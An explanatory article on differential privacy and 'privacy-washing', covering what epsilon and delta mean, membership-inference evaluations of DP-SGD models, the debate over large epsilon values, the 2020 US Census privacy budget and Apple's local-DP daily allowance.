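# Privacy-washing with differential privacy: how a formal guarantee can promise more than it protects

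## What differential privacy promises and what privacy-washing means

A randomized algorithm satisfies differential privacy (DP) if adding or removing one unit of data, such as one person's record, changes the probability of any output by only a limited amount. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. For example, a statistical agency adds noise to its tables, or an AI company adds it to each step of training a model. The result still reflects the population but depends very little on any one member. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the US Census Bureau, Israel's Ministry of Health, Google, Apple, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook among the organizations that have deployed DP.

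Whoever runs the algorithm chooses a number, epsilon (ε), that limits how much the result can depend on one person. With ε at 0.1, one participant's data hardly affects the outcome, but with ε at 15, it can change the probability of an output by a factor of more than three million. The owners of both systems can truthfully call them differentially private.

### Privacy-washing and privacy theater

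Privacy-washing, a term modeled on whitewashing and greenwashing, means presenting a product or dataset as more private than it is. *Privacy Washing Is a Dirty Business*, an article from the nonprofit media outlet Privacy Guides, attributes the practice to negligence, incompetence or malice, and adds that knowing which it was usually doesn't help the people whose data leaks.

Privacy theater is an older term. The security writer Bruce Schneier had popularized "security theater" for measures that look impressive but protect nobody, and the Freedom to Tinker blog post *Privacy Theater* applied the idea to the long privacy policies that websites publish and hardly anyone reads. Rohit Khare's 2009 TechCrunch article of the same title used the example of RockYou, a company that lost control of 32 million user accounts. Microsoft's *In social media is privacy the first casualty* recounts that RockYou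 had been storing all the passwords unencrypted.

Both terms have since reached DP. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, borrow Khare's definition: the "feeling of improved privacy while doing little or nothing to actually improve privacy." Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of DP, has made the same complaint about her own invention. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, warned that a careless implementation "delivers privacy mostly in name." And Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Comment on “NIST SP 800-226”*, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that organizations might use DP to "privacy wash" their data systems. (A newer cousin, "anonymity-washing," concerns data that people call anonymous.)

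A misleading DP claim can come about in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

An organization may use a sound algorithm with a valid proof but choose an ε so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. This can happen without any intent to mislead. In 2016, Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven organizations (every organization they knew to be using DP) and found no agreed method for choosing ε. Some teams ran simulations, some started from an earlier system's value, and one interviewee said the choice was arbitrary. Almost all put the usefulness of the data ahead of privacy.

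An organization can also apply a sound guarantee outside its scope, even if everyone involved is sincere. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything*, a talk at the Real World Crypto conference in 2026, examined two schemes for searching encrypted files on a server. The server can't read the files but can detect which ones a search accesses, and the designers of both schemes offered DP to protect that pattern. The speakers objected that DP limits one particular kind of leak, which may not be the kind that users of an encrypted system need to prevent.

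The remaining case is deliberate misrepresentation, in which a company knows that its ε is very large, or that the guarantee covers only a small part of its product, and advertises differential privacy anyway. One of the 12 DP experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed wanted fuller disclosure to stop "people hiding things they are doing." But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is being deceptive, because one that doesn't disclose its ε may be hiding a bad value or may never have considered what a good one would be. A definition of privacy-washing that required intent to deceive would therefore miss unintentional cases of bad parameters and misapplied guarantees, which do the same damage.

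These problems do not make DP worse than other privacy methods. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that ε is hard to judge because privacy risk is hard to judge under any method, and that complaints about ε push decision-makers toward techniques with no guarantee. That seems right, but it is also a reason to insist that organizations disclose ε, since a measure of how weak the protection is can only be useful if they report it.

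### The definition

Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients with diabetes every week, and the figure falls from 412 to 411. Anyone who knows which single patient left in between can infer that this patient has diabetes, even though the hospital published no names. The hospital can remedy this by adding noise, a small random amount, to each figure, so that a drop of one could just as well be due to chance.

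DP makes "could just as well be chance" exact. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D is the real dataset, say the hospital's records. D′ is a neighboring dataset, identical to D except for a single privacy unit. The designers choose what counts as a unit, which could be a record, a text sequence, a day of a user's activity, or a whole user. In some versions neighbors differ by adding or removing a unit, and in others by replacing one. Replacing a unit amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε doesn't mean quite the same thing in both. A(D) is the output of the algorithm on D, and S is any set of outputs, such as those where the published count is above 420. P is a probability over the algorithm's random noise, with the data held fixed. e is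 the constant 2.718…, and e^ε is the largest factor by which the two probabilities may differ, apart from δ. The limit works in both directions because D and D′ can swap places.

Suppose an outcome has a 10 percent chance when a patient is not in the dataset. If δ = 0, adding her can raise that chance to at most about 11 percent with ε = 0.1, but to more than 99 percent with ε = 5.

Delta (δ) is a small additional probability by which the algorithm may exceed the ε limit. An algorithm that adds no noise and publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies the definition, even with ε = 0. With a million people and δ at one in 100,000, it would publish about ten full records. So δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, and a claim that gives ε without δ does not rule out such an algorithm.

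The great strength of the definition is that it contains no assumption about who is attacking or what they already know, so the guarantee still holds if someone else leaks another dataset ten years later. The promise is also relative. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who refused to take part, and DP does not count that as a loss of privacy. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. DP only limits how much one unit of data can change the probabilities of the outputs, so it does not support that guarantee.

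Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not of its output, so nobody can tell from a published table or a finished model alone that the process behind it was differentially private. Outsiders depend on what the owner discloses, or on attacks that might show that the owner's claim is false.

### A survey with two coins

The simplest working example of differential privacy is randomized response, a 1965 survey technique for asking embarrassing questions that predates the theory. Smart and colleagues describe it with a survey of students about illegal drugs. Each student flips a coin in private. On heads, the student writes the true answer. On tails, the student flips again and writes "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

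A student who has used drugs writes "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. One who hasn't writes "yes" only when the coins require it, with probability ¼. The ratio is 3. For "no", the two probabilities are swapped, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller is still 3. So e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

Suppose a teacher believes that a fifth of the class has used drugs, and then sees one student's "yes." A factor of 3 raises the odds that this student has used drugs from 1:4 to 3:4. The teacher's estimate more than doubles, from 20 percent to about 43 percent, but the student can still plausibly say that the answer came from the coin.

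The researcher can still estimate the share of drug users. If y of n students answer "yes," the estimate is 2(y/n − ¼). With 350 "yes" answers out of 1,000, the estimate is 20 percent.

If a die replaces the first coin and students answer truthfully unless they roll a 1, the procedure looks nearly the same to a student filling in the form, and the estimate becomes more accurate. But a drug user now writes "yes" with probability 11/12 and a non-user with probability 1/12, so ε is ln 11, about 2.4. A teacher who sees a "yes" raises their estimate of the chance that the student uses drugs from 20 percent to 73 percent.

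The parameter ε caps the worst-case ratio between two probabilities, but how much an observer learns in practice also depends on the mechanism. Cyffers extends the method to a choice among 3,790 emoji, where the phone reports either the true one or a random other one. At ε = ln 3, the report is wrong 99.92 percent of the time. For it to be right three times in four, as with the two coins, ε has to be about 9.3.

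### What the guarantee survives, and what wears it down

Once a differentially private algorithm has produced its output, no analysis of that output, called post-processing, can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the raw data again. The researcher can average the coin-flip answers, publish them or train a neural network on them, and ε for each student is still ln 3.

By the rule of composition, privacy losses add up when the same person's data goes into more than one computation, even if the second computation uses the first one's result. If the students answer the same question twice with fresh coins, a drug user writes "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and a non-user with probability 1/16. The ratio is 9, so ε is ln 3 + ln 3, about 2.2. Organizations that take this seriously set a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total loss. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a budget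 of 2, which allows two computations at ε = 1, or one at 1 and two at ½. Once the budget is used up, the organization retires the dataset.

Small losses pile up quickly. For an experiment on browser histories, Smart and colleagues described a scheme that would record which of 200 websites a person had visited and change a quarter of the answers at random. Each answer taken alone has exactly the protection of the two coins. The ε for the whole list is 220. (For long series of noisy steps, mathematicians have tighter sums than plain addition, but the total still grows.)

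Group privacy applies when several units change together. An algorithm with a guarantee of ε for one unit has a guarantee of kε for any k units, because changing the units one at a time multiplies the allowed factor by e^ε at each step. If ε = 0.5 for each person, a household of four has a guarantee of ε = 2, and the allowed factor rises from about 1.6 to about 7.4. The "group" can also be one person with four records, if the privacy unit is a record. The parameter δ also grows, by more than a factor of k.

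### Central and local

The two-coin survey uses local DP, in which each person or device adds noise before sending anything, so only the student knows the true answer. In central DP, which the hospital count uses, a trusted server holds the raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes.

The central model is much more accurate than the local model at the same ε. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and the organization wants the number of "yes" answers with ε = ln 3. If each person randomizes their answer by flipping coins, the estimate will typically be off by about 87. If a central server counts the true answers and then adds suitable noise once, the estimate will typically be off by one or two. An organization that wants detailed results can therefore use a smaller ε in the central model, while one that uses the local model is under pressure to raise it.

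In exchange, central DP requires users to trust whoever holds their data. The guarantee covers the published output, but the raw records sit on a server where thieves can steal them, employees can read them and courts can subpoena them. If two companies quote the same ε but one uses local DP and the other central, their users take quite different risks. Apple uses local DP to collect usage data from its devices. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* treats central DP as the default and marks the exceptions.

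### One training step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which to move the model's parameters so as to reduce its error on them (the gradient), moves a little that way and repeats. Nothing in this stops a model from memorizing an odd example. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with DP, changes the procedure, and *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a tutorial on the website differentialprivacy.org, explains how. One step goes like this:

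1. The program samples a batch at random from the training data. If a batch holds about 1,000 examples out of a million, any given example sits out 99.9 percent of the steps, and the privacy proof takes credit for that. The proof does not carry over automatically to a program that just shuffles the data and works through it in order, as many do.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means shortening it if it exceeds a fixed length. With the limit at 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to 1 and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. Ordinary training often clips the average over the batch, but that would not do here, because a single strange record could still dominate the average.
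3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, in proportion to the clipping limit. Since no example can contribute more than that limit, the noise can hide any of them.
4. It updates the parameters with the noisy result.
5. It records the privacy loss. A piece of software, the privacy accountant, combines the losses of all the steps and reports a total ε for a chosen δ.

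After the last training step, the owner can publish the model, and people can query it as often as they like, without increasing the ε of the training data, because post-processing a differentially private output doesn't weaken its guarantee. If the owner trains again on the same data, the privacy losses add up.

Differential privacy makes models less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Cyffers puts the best ordinary models at around 90 percent accuracy and a fully private one with ε = 8 at 39.2 percent. Developers who need a working product therefore have a reason to choose a larger ε or a guarantee that covers less of the training, since either can recover much of the lost accuracy.

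The usual way to test whether a model leaks information about people is membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training dataset, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident on that person's record. If the dataset contains only patients of a cancer clinic, correctly guessing that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

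DP limits how accurate an attacker can be when guessing whether someone is a member of the dataset. The attacker can mistake a non-member for a member or miss a member. As Cyffers explains, e^ε times either error rate plus the other must be at least 1 − δ. If δ is zero and the attacker makes both errors equally often, the attacker must be wrong at least a quarter of the time at ε = ln 3. At ε = 5, that minimum falls below 1 percent, so the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker who is almost always right.

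### What a complete claim has to state

The statement "we use differential privacy" leaves out nearly everything that the arithmetic above depends on, and adding the value of ε is not enough. "Everything besides epsilon is overlooked," one expert told Dibia and colleagues, and seven of the 12 experts said that people neglect the privacy unit. NIST's draft guidance of 2023 pictured the guarantee as a pyramid, which Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes as having ε at the tip, algorithms and their correctness in the middle, and security, trust and data collection at the base. Dwork and colleagues had proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" that would require organizations to disclose and justify such details.

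Put together, these proposals come down to six facts:

- ε and δ, as totals for everything the organization does with the data in question. Experts differ on how much of this to show the public. One told Dibia and colleagues that δ might be more than ordinary users need, since practice has largely settled on tiny values, but someone checking the claim needs both.
- The privacy unit. Protecting one film that a viewer watched is much less than protecting the viewer's whole history. Specialists stumble over this as well: Dibia and colleagues mention a data release with such a confusing statement of its unit that DP researchers took the guarantee to be weaker than it was, and its authors had to clarify.
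- What the guarantee covers: which data, which outputs and which stages of the system. A model's owner may have applied DP only to the last round of training.
- Who is trusted. Someone may hold the raw data, and the claim should say who, or say that noise goes in before the data leaves the device.
- The period of time. If the same people's data goes in daily at ε = 1, plain addition gives 365 after a year.
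- Evidence that the code is correct, such as open source code, an outside review or a privacy audit, in which testers attack the system to measure how much it leaks at least. An audit that finds more leakage than the stated ε allows has found an error. One that finds less has only shown what those particular attacks could do.

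## How large a value of epsilon still protects anyone

Nobody has settled which values of ε count as small. Cynthia Dwork has recommended staying at or below 1, machine-learning researchers often report 8, and the US Census Bureau published its 2020 redistricting data with a total ε of 19.61. Because ε is an exponent, these values are hard to compare by eye, so it helps to convert each one into the certainty an attacker could reach.

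### From ε to an attacker's certainty

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Anna's record was in the dataset behind a published model. He starts with some probability that it was, called the prior, then studies the model and updates. By Bayes' rule, his new odds are his old odds times a ratio: how probable this model was with Anna's record in the data, divided by how probable it was without. If δ is zero, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, so

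odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds before

With a prior of 50 percent, the ceiling on his certainty is 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) puts it at 73.1 percent for ε = 1 and 99.995 percent for ε = 10. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the formula for any other prior, and the prior turns out to matter a great deal. The table shows the most certain an attacker can become:

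| ε | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 2.2% |

Suppose a dataset comes from a cancer clinic that has treated one in a hundred people in town. An attacker who knows nothing else about Anna would put the chance that she was a patient at 1 percent. If ε is 1, the data can raise his estimate to 2.7 percent at most, so he still has no good reason to think she was a patient. If ε is 8, his estimate could reach 97 percent. A colleague who once saw her in the clinic's parking lot might start at 50 percent, and he could become nearly certain even at ε = 5. But someone searching a whole country for the members of a small dataset might start at one in a million and reach only 0.3 percent at ε = 8. A large ε therefore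 protects people best from attackers who have no particular reason to suspect them.

### What a badly chosen δ does

These ceilings assume that δ is zero. A small δ barely changes the attacker's average success (at δ = 10⁻⁵, it adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point), but a few people can still suffer a severe loss of privacy.

The algorithm from the previous section, which publishes each record unaltered with probability δ, has an ε of 0 but gives no privacy to the people whose records it publishes. In a dataset of n people, the chance that it publishes at least one record is 1 − (1 − δ)^n. For 50,000 people, that chance is 63 percent with δ = 1/50,000, 39 percent with δ = 10⁻⁵, and 0.005 percent with δ = 10⁻⁹.

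*The Limits of Differential Privacy*, a 2021 opinion article in Communications of the ACM by Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, quotes a textbook warning that values of δ around 1/n are "very dangerous" for this reason. The article criticizes an influential 2016 paper on DP-SGD for setting δ to 10⁻⁵ with training sets of 50,000 and 60,000 images.

The charge is fair if we consider only the two published numbers, which don't rule out an algorithm that publishes records. But DP-SGD instead adds bell-curve noise at every step, and with such noise δ only accounts for rare outputs that favor one dataset by more than a factor of e^ε, often only slightly more. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) remark in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that people often misinterpret δ. Reading it as the chance of total exposure is wrong for DP-SGD, although it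 is right for the algorithm that publishes records.

### The case that large values are empty

Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, explain ε in terms of the coin-flip survey. For a yes-or-no question, ε = 8 corresponds to people telling the truth with probability 0.9997. They lie about once in 3,000 answers, so hardly anyone can plausibly deny their answer. The review concludes that even values between 1 and 10, which machine-learning researchers regard as an achievement, aren't safe. Frank McSherry, another inventor of DP, reportedly called ε = 14, a value Apple had used, pointless.

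Developers choose large values of ε because small ones make their models much less accurate. In the 2016 work on DP-SGD, an image classifier that was 86 percent accurate without differential privacy dropped to 73 percent at ε = 8 and to 67 percent at ε = 2.

Critics argue that when ε is too large for the formula to limit an attacker, a developer who runs DP-SGD is only adding noise, with no formal guarantee that it protects anyone. Statistical agencies did the same for decades, but they tested whether the noise worked. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues found that machine-learning developers very seldom do. In their review's experiments, ordinary techniques against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) gave a better balance between accuracy, privacy and the computation required than DP did.

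In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, under the heading "DP guarantees do not hold for large ε", Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) argue that the output reveals nothing about any individual only when ε = 0, and that it is then useless. Any positive ε gives up this perfect secrecy, so an organization has to check afterwards how much protection the noise gave.

Taken literally, the heading is wrong. The inequality holds at ε = 50 just as it does at ε = 0.5; it merely allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The appeal to perfect secrecy also proves too much, because it would condemn ε = 0.1, where an attacker who starts at 50 percent can't get past 52.5. What survives is a practical claim, and a good one: at large ε, the evidence for privacy has to come from somewhere other than the formula. (The three critical works come from one circle of researchers around a university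 in Tarragona, so they amount to one opinion rather than three. In their 2025 paper, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez favor a version of k-anonymity, an older method that hides each record among at least k similar ones.)

### The reply that ε describes the worst case

Cyffers answers with the emoji example from the previous section, where the phone's report is wrong a quarter of the time even at an ε of about 9.3. In a yes-or-no survey, the true answer is e^ε times as likely as the only false one. With 3,790 emoji, the true one is e^ε times as likely as each of the 3,789 false ones, but the probabilities of the false ones add up. At ε = 8, the phone would report the true emoji only 44 percent of the time, while the survey respondent would tell the truth 99.97 percent of the time. A trained neural network has vastly more possible outputs than there are emoji, so intuitions from coin flips tend to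 be too pessimistic about how much a large ε protects.

But the wrong answers in this example protect Anna only from people who can't rule them out. An observer with no idea which emoji she prefers gives each one a 0.03 percent chance. After one report at ε = 9.3, he is 75 percent sure that she prefers the reported one. If he had already narrowed it down to two, and the phone reports one of them, he is 99.99 percent sure.

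Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, formalized this dependence on the attacker's knowledge. The worst-case attacker in the DP definition may know every record in the dataset except the one in question. The attacker in their analysis knows only a list of candidates, such as all the patients of a hospital, half of whom were randomly selected for the dataset. They studied the exponential mechanism, a standard DP method that picks one option from a list at random and favors the better ones. For certain populations, a mechanism with an ε of 7.5 against the worst-case attacker had an ε of 0.1 against the less informed one. This lowered the attacker's maximum chance of correctly guessing whether a person's record was in the dataset from 99.9 percent to 52.5 percent.

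In the same work's simulations, the advantage shrank as the data became more spread out, because widely spread data contains outliers, which are easier to recognize. Outliers therefore benefit least, and a patient with a rare disease can't count on the protection that more typical patients get.

Cyffers doesn't defend every large ε. She writes that if careful accounting still produces a very high value, developers can use the algorithm "without claiming full privacy guarantees". She and the critics therefore nearly agree on what anyone may advertise. They disagree about whether the noise is still worth adding, and experiments can help answer that question.

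### What attacks on real models achieve

Most published attacks fail against DP-SGD at values of ε that critics call meaningless. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes four membership inference attacks on image classifiers trained on 30,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Each attack was scored by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.50. Against plain DP-SGD, the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.50 at every ε from 0.1 to 8. *DIME* (2026) reports the same pattern for image generators. Five attacks on models trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs did little better than chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and the paper calls DP-SGD a "complete defense".

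An attack's average success over a whole dataset can hide a much higher risk to individual members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They tested an attack on ordinary, unprotected models, with a false-alarm rate of one non-member in a thousand. It detected about 4 percent of members across the whole dataset, but succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on the single most exposed picture. The exposed pictures tended to be odd ones, such as a boat on land or a person with the label "truck".

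So Aerni and colleagues tested defenses on pictures of that kind. They prepared 500 "canaries", for instance by mislabeling pictures, and trained 64 models for each defense, including each canary in the training data of a random half of them. They then attacked each model, using the other 63 to learn how a model behaves when trained with and without a given canary. One version of DP-SGD had an ε above 3,000, and another, tuned for higher accuracy, had an ε above 10⁸. Both values are worthless as guarantees. Yet the best of five defenses without any formal guarantee leaked ten times as much as the version with ε above 3,000. The defenses that were as accurate as the version tuned for accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did.

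One of those five defenses works by limiting overfitting, so the result counts against Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' preference for such techniques, at least for protecting the most exposed people. But when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to around 92 percent, it no longer gave reasonable protection either.

A contest that NIST ran in 2025 produced a clearer case of a large ε that leaks. It concerned federated learning, in which several organizations train a joint model and share model updates instead of raw data. Four participants trained models to predict the color of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the coordinating server, had the help of one participant, and had to work out which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated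 Learning*, combined seven attack models and a measure of the target model's error into one attack, with these results:

| | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly (guessing gives about 26%) | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Members detected with at most 1% false alarms | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a jointly trained model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

The middle row rests on only 13 members, so a single extra hit moves it by almost eight points. The contest also favored attackers, because the participants trained for so long on so few records that overfitting was severe. The bottom row comes from a separate simulation with shorter rounds of training. Still, a simpler attack that found 92 percent of members in the unprotected model found none at ε = 200 with the same limit on false alarms. Anyone who had tried only that attack would have declared ε = 200 safe.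 Both attacks failed at ε = 10, but the soybean model no longer worked.

In 2019, *Stolen Memories* had already reached a similar conclusion using an attack that inspects a model's internals, saying that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

How large ε can be and still protect people also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could reconstruct patients' scans from a model's training updates. Their realistic attacker could tamper with the model but knew nothing about the contents of the images. This attacker recovered every image without DP but none with DP at an ε of a billion or more, even though the theoretical upper bound on a worst-case attacker's success was 100 percent. A little noise can be enough to prevent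 reconstruction because a scan contains millions of bits, whereas a membership attack has to extract only a single yes or no.

The choice of ε greatly affects how useful the model is to the hospital. On a set of 131 liver scans, the unprotected model outlined tumors with a score of 28 out of 100. At ε = 8 the score was 3, and at ε = 10⁹ it was 30. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data with no DP at all is negligent. That is a reasonable argument for adding noise, but it doesn't justify advertising it. A hospital could truthfully call the model with ε = 10⁹ "differentially private" even though its patients would have no guarantee against someone trying to find out whether they were in the data.

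Measurements like these also go out of date, because a failed attack on a model with ε = 200 is evidence only about that attack. A bound at ε = 0.5 applies even to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Why one pair of numbers misleads

Part of the gap between the formula and the experiments comes from the way researchers report the guarantee. Most DP algorithms satisfy a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, where a smaller δ means a larger ε. Papers usually report one point on that curve. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single point can make an algorithm's privacy look much weaker than it is, and can make the weaker of two algorithms look stronger.

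Their example of the first error is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attacker accepts false alarms on 10 percent of non-members. Judging by ε and δ alone, the attacker might detect more than 99.9 percent of members, but the full curve shows that no attack can detect more than 61 percent at that false-alarm rate. If members and non-members are equally common, even the best possible attacker would guess correctly about 78 percent of the time, far below the 99.97 percent in the table above. So models that resist attacks at ε = 8 do so partly because the noise protects more than the reported pair indicates, and partly because the attackers lack information.

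The second error is comparing two algorithms by ε when their values of δ differ. The Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise to a result, is less private with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ than with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the first guarantee is equivalent to an ε of about 8.3. Researchers commonly choose δ based on the size of the dataset, so readers often can't directly rank the values of ε in papers that use different datasets.

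Gomez and colleagues propose to report a single number instead, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. Picture two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. The attacker sees one number, drawn from one of the curves, and has to say which. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling whether Anna is in the data is at least as hard as this game. For a given rate of false alarms, the largest share of members that any attack can detect is

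Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. A smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee, whatever the dataset. Some values:

| μ | Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Members detected at 1% false alarms, at most | Correct guesses with a 50% prior, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 9.2% | 69% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 84% |

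To find μ, a developer computes the algorithm's exact curve with a privacy accountant and takes the smallest μ that never overstates the protection. Software can then calculate the "regret", or how far the reported guarantee lies from the exact one. For the image classifier with ε = 8, Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* reports a regret of 0.1 percent for μ and 21 percent for the usual (ε, δ) pair.

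The number μ is a poor summary of an algorithm whose noise doesn't resemble a bell curve. The two-coin survey, with ε = 1.1, has a μ of about 1.35, slightly worse than the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With that μ, an attacker could detect 16 percent of the people he is looking for at 1 percent false alarms, but the coins actually let him detect only 3 percent. For some algorithms that pick a winner from noisy votes, nobody has yet worked out the exact curve. The algorithm that publishes random records has no finite μ, which is arguably an advantage of the measure, since a developer can't hide that kind of failure behind a small number.

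Cyffers would keep (ε, δ) for public reports and use the sharper measures internally. Nearly every variant converts to that pair, and she thinks its order of magnitude is what matters. The order of magnitude is enough to compare an ε of 2 with an ε of 200. But the difference between 61 percent and 99.9 percent is too large to ignore when judging a single DP-SGD model, and an organization that has already run a privacy accountant can report μ with almost no extra work.

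### The 2020 US Census

The best-known large ε is the one the US Census Bureau chose publicly for the 2020 census. The Bureau has to publish detailed population counts, which states use to draw electoral districts, but the law also requires it to keep individual answers confidential. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, it protected those answers mainly by swapping data between records. For 2020, it adopted differential privacy as its principal method, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes.

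The Census Bureau first tried the system on data from the 2010 census and let users compare the results with the published figures. During development, it used ε = 4.0 for data on persons and 0.5 for data on housing. Users complained that the errors were unacceptable. The Bureau blamed the fixed budget and said later versions would not have to keep to it (*New DAS Phase*). After more than 600 test runs, it raised the values to 10.3 and 1.9 (*New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). A committee of senior officials made the final decision that June. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives the chosen values as 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing, 19.61 in all. Most of the increase went to total population and to race and ethnicity in areas larger than a single block.

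The Census Bureau mostly started from the accuracy that users needed and raised ε until the data met it. But it turned down requests for near-perfect accuracy in individual blocks, citing its legal duty to protect privacy (Census Bureau, 2021). In the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*, Ron Jarmin, then acting director, said that the decisions "strike the best balance" between usable statistics and confidentiality.

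Critics attacked the choice from both sides. Many data users still thought there was too much noise. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* points out that the Bureau has to divide the total budget among a great many queries, so each may get only a small share and lose accuracy. Other critics, whom the Communications of the ACM article cites, argued that the law requires the Bureau to prevent anyone from identifying respondents, but not to mask their characteristics. (A US ban on added noise followed in 2026.)

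From a privacy standpoint, an ε of 19.61 looks absurd. It allows an attacker's odds of being right to grow by a factor of more than 300 million, which can raise a one-in-a-million chance to 99.7 percent. The National Academies found it "harder to know" how much protection such high values achieve in practice. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue more sharply that large values defeat the purpose of a formal guarantee, and they cite a later allocation by the Bureau, with an ε above 50, as an example.

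Kifer and colleagues, most of them at the Bureau, reply that summing up the protection in one number is a mistake. An attacker usually wants a specific fact, such as a particular woman's race or age, and only part of the privacy budget may be relevant to it. The mathematics can give a separate, tighter limit for each such question. Limits of this kind also suit the census better than membership inference does, because nearly everyone is in the data and membership is no secret.

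Since the Bureau has published how it divides its budget, outsiders can check the total. Gomez and colleagues did so for the August 2022 allocation and found μ = 2.702. At that value, an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and considers two answers equally likely for one woman would guess hers correctly at most about 91 percent of the time. That is weak protection, but considerably better than the near certainty that an ε of 19.61 seems to allow.

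## Privacy loss that accumulates or is never counted

The US census takes place every ten years, so its total ε covers one large collection. A phone maker tracking which emoji are popular has to collect data from the same people repeatedly, and under the composition rule each report adds to their privacy loss. The best-documented case is Apple, which announced in June 2016 that it would collect some usage data with local differential privacy.

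### Apple's daily allowance

At first the system covered four kinds of data: emoji, newly typed words, search queries ("lookup hints") and deep links, which open a particular page inside an app. Apple did not publish its ε or say how much data one device could send. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) derived both from the software.

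The researchers used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into roughly readable code, and a debugger, which let them watch the program run. They typed emoji and made-up words on a Mac, then checked what appeared in the system's database and in the report files bound for Apple. Four configuration files listed 160 types of data, such as new words in Russian, and assigned each a noise algorithm and an ε per item. The files also set how many items the Mac could send and how often it renewed that allowance. The researchers changed some of these values and confirmed that the noise changed accordingly.

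For the four original kinds of data, the files allowed the following:

| | Items per day | ε per item | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search queries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep links | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

An ε of 1 or 2 per item is respectable. Apple had not advertised any figure, though later papers sometimes describe this as the one it advertised.

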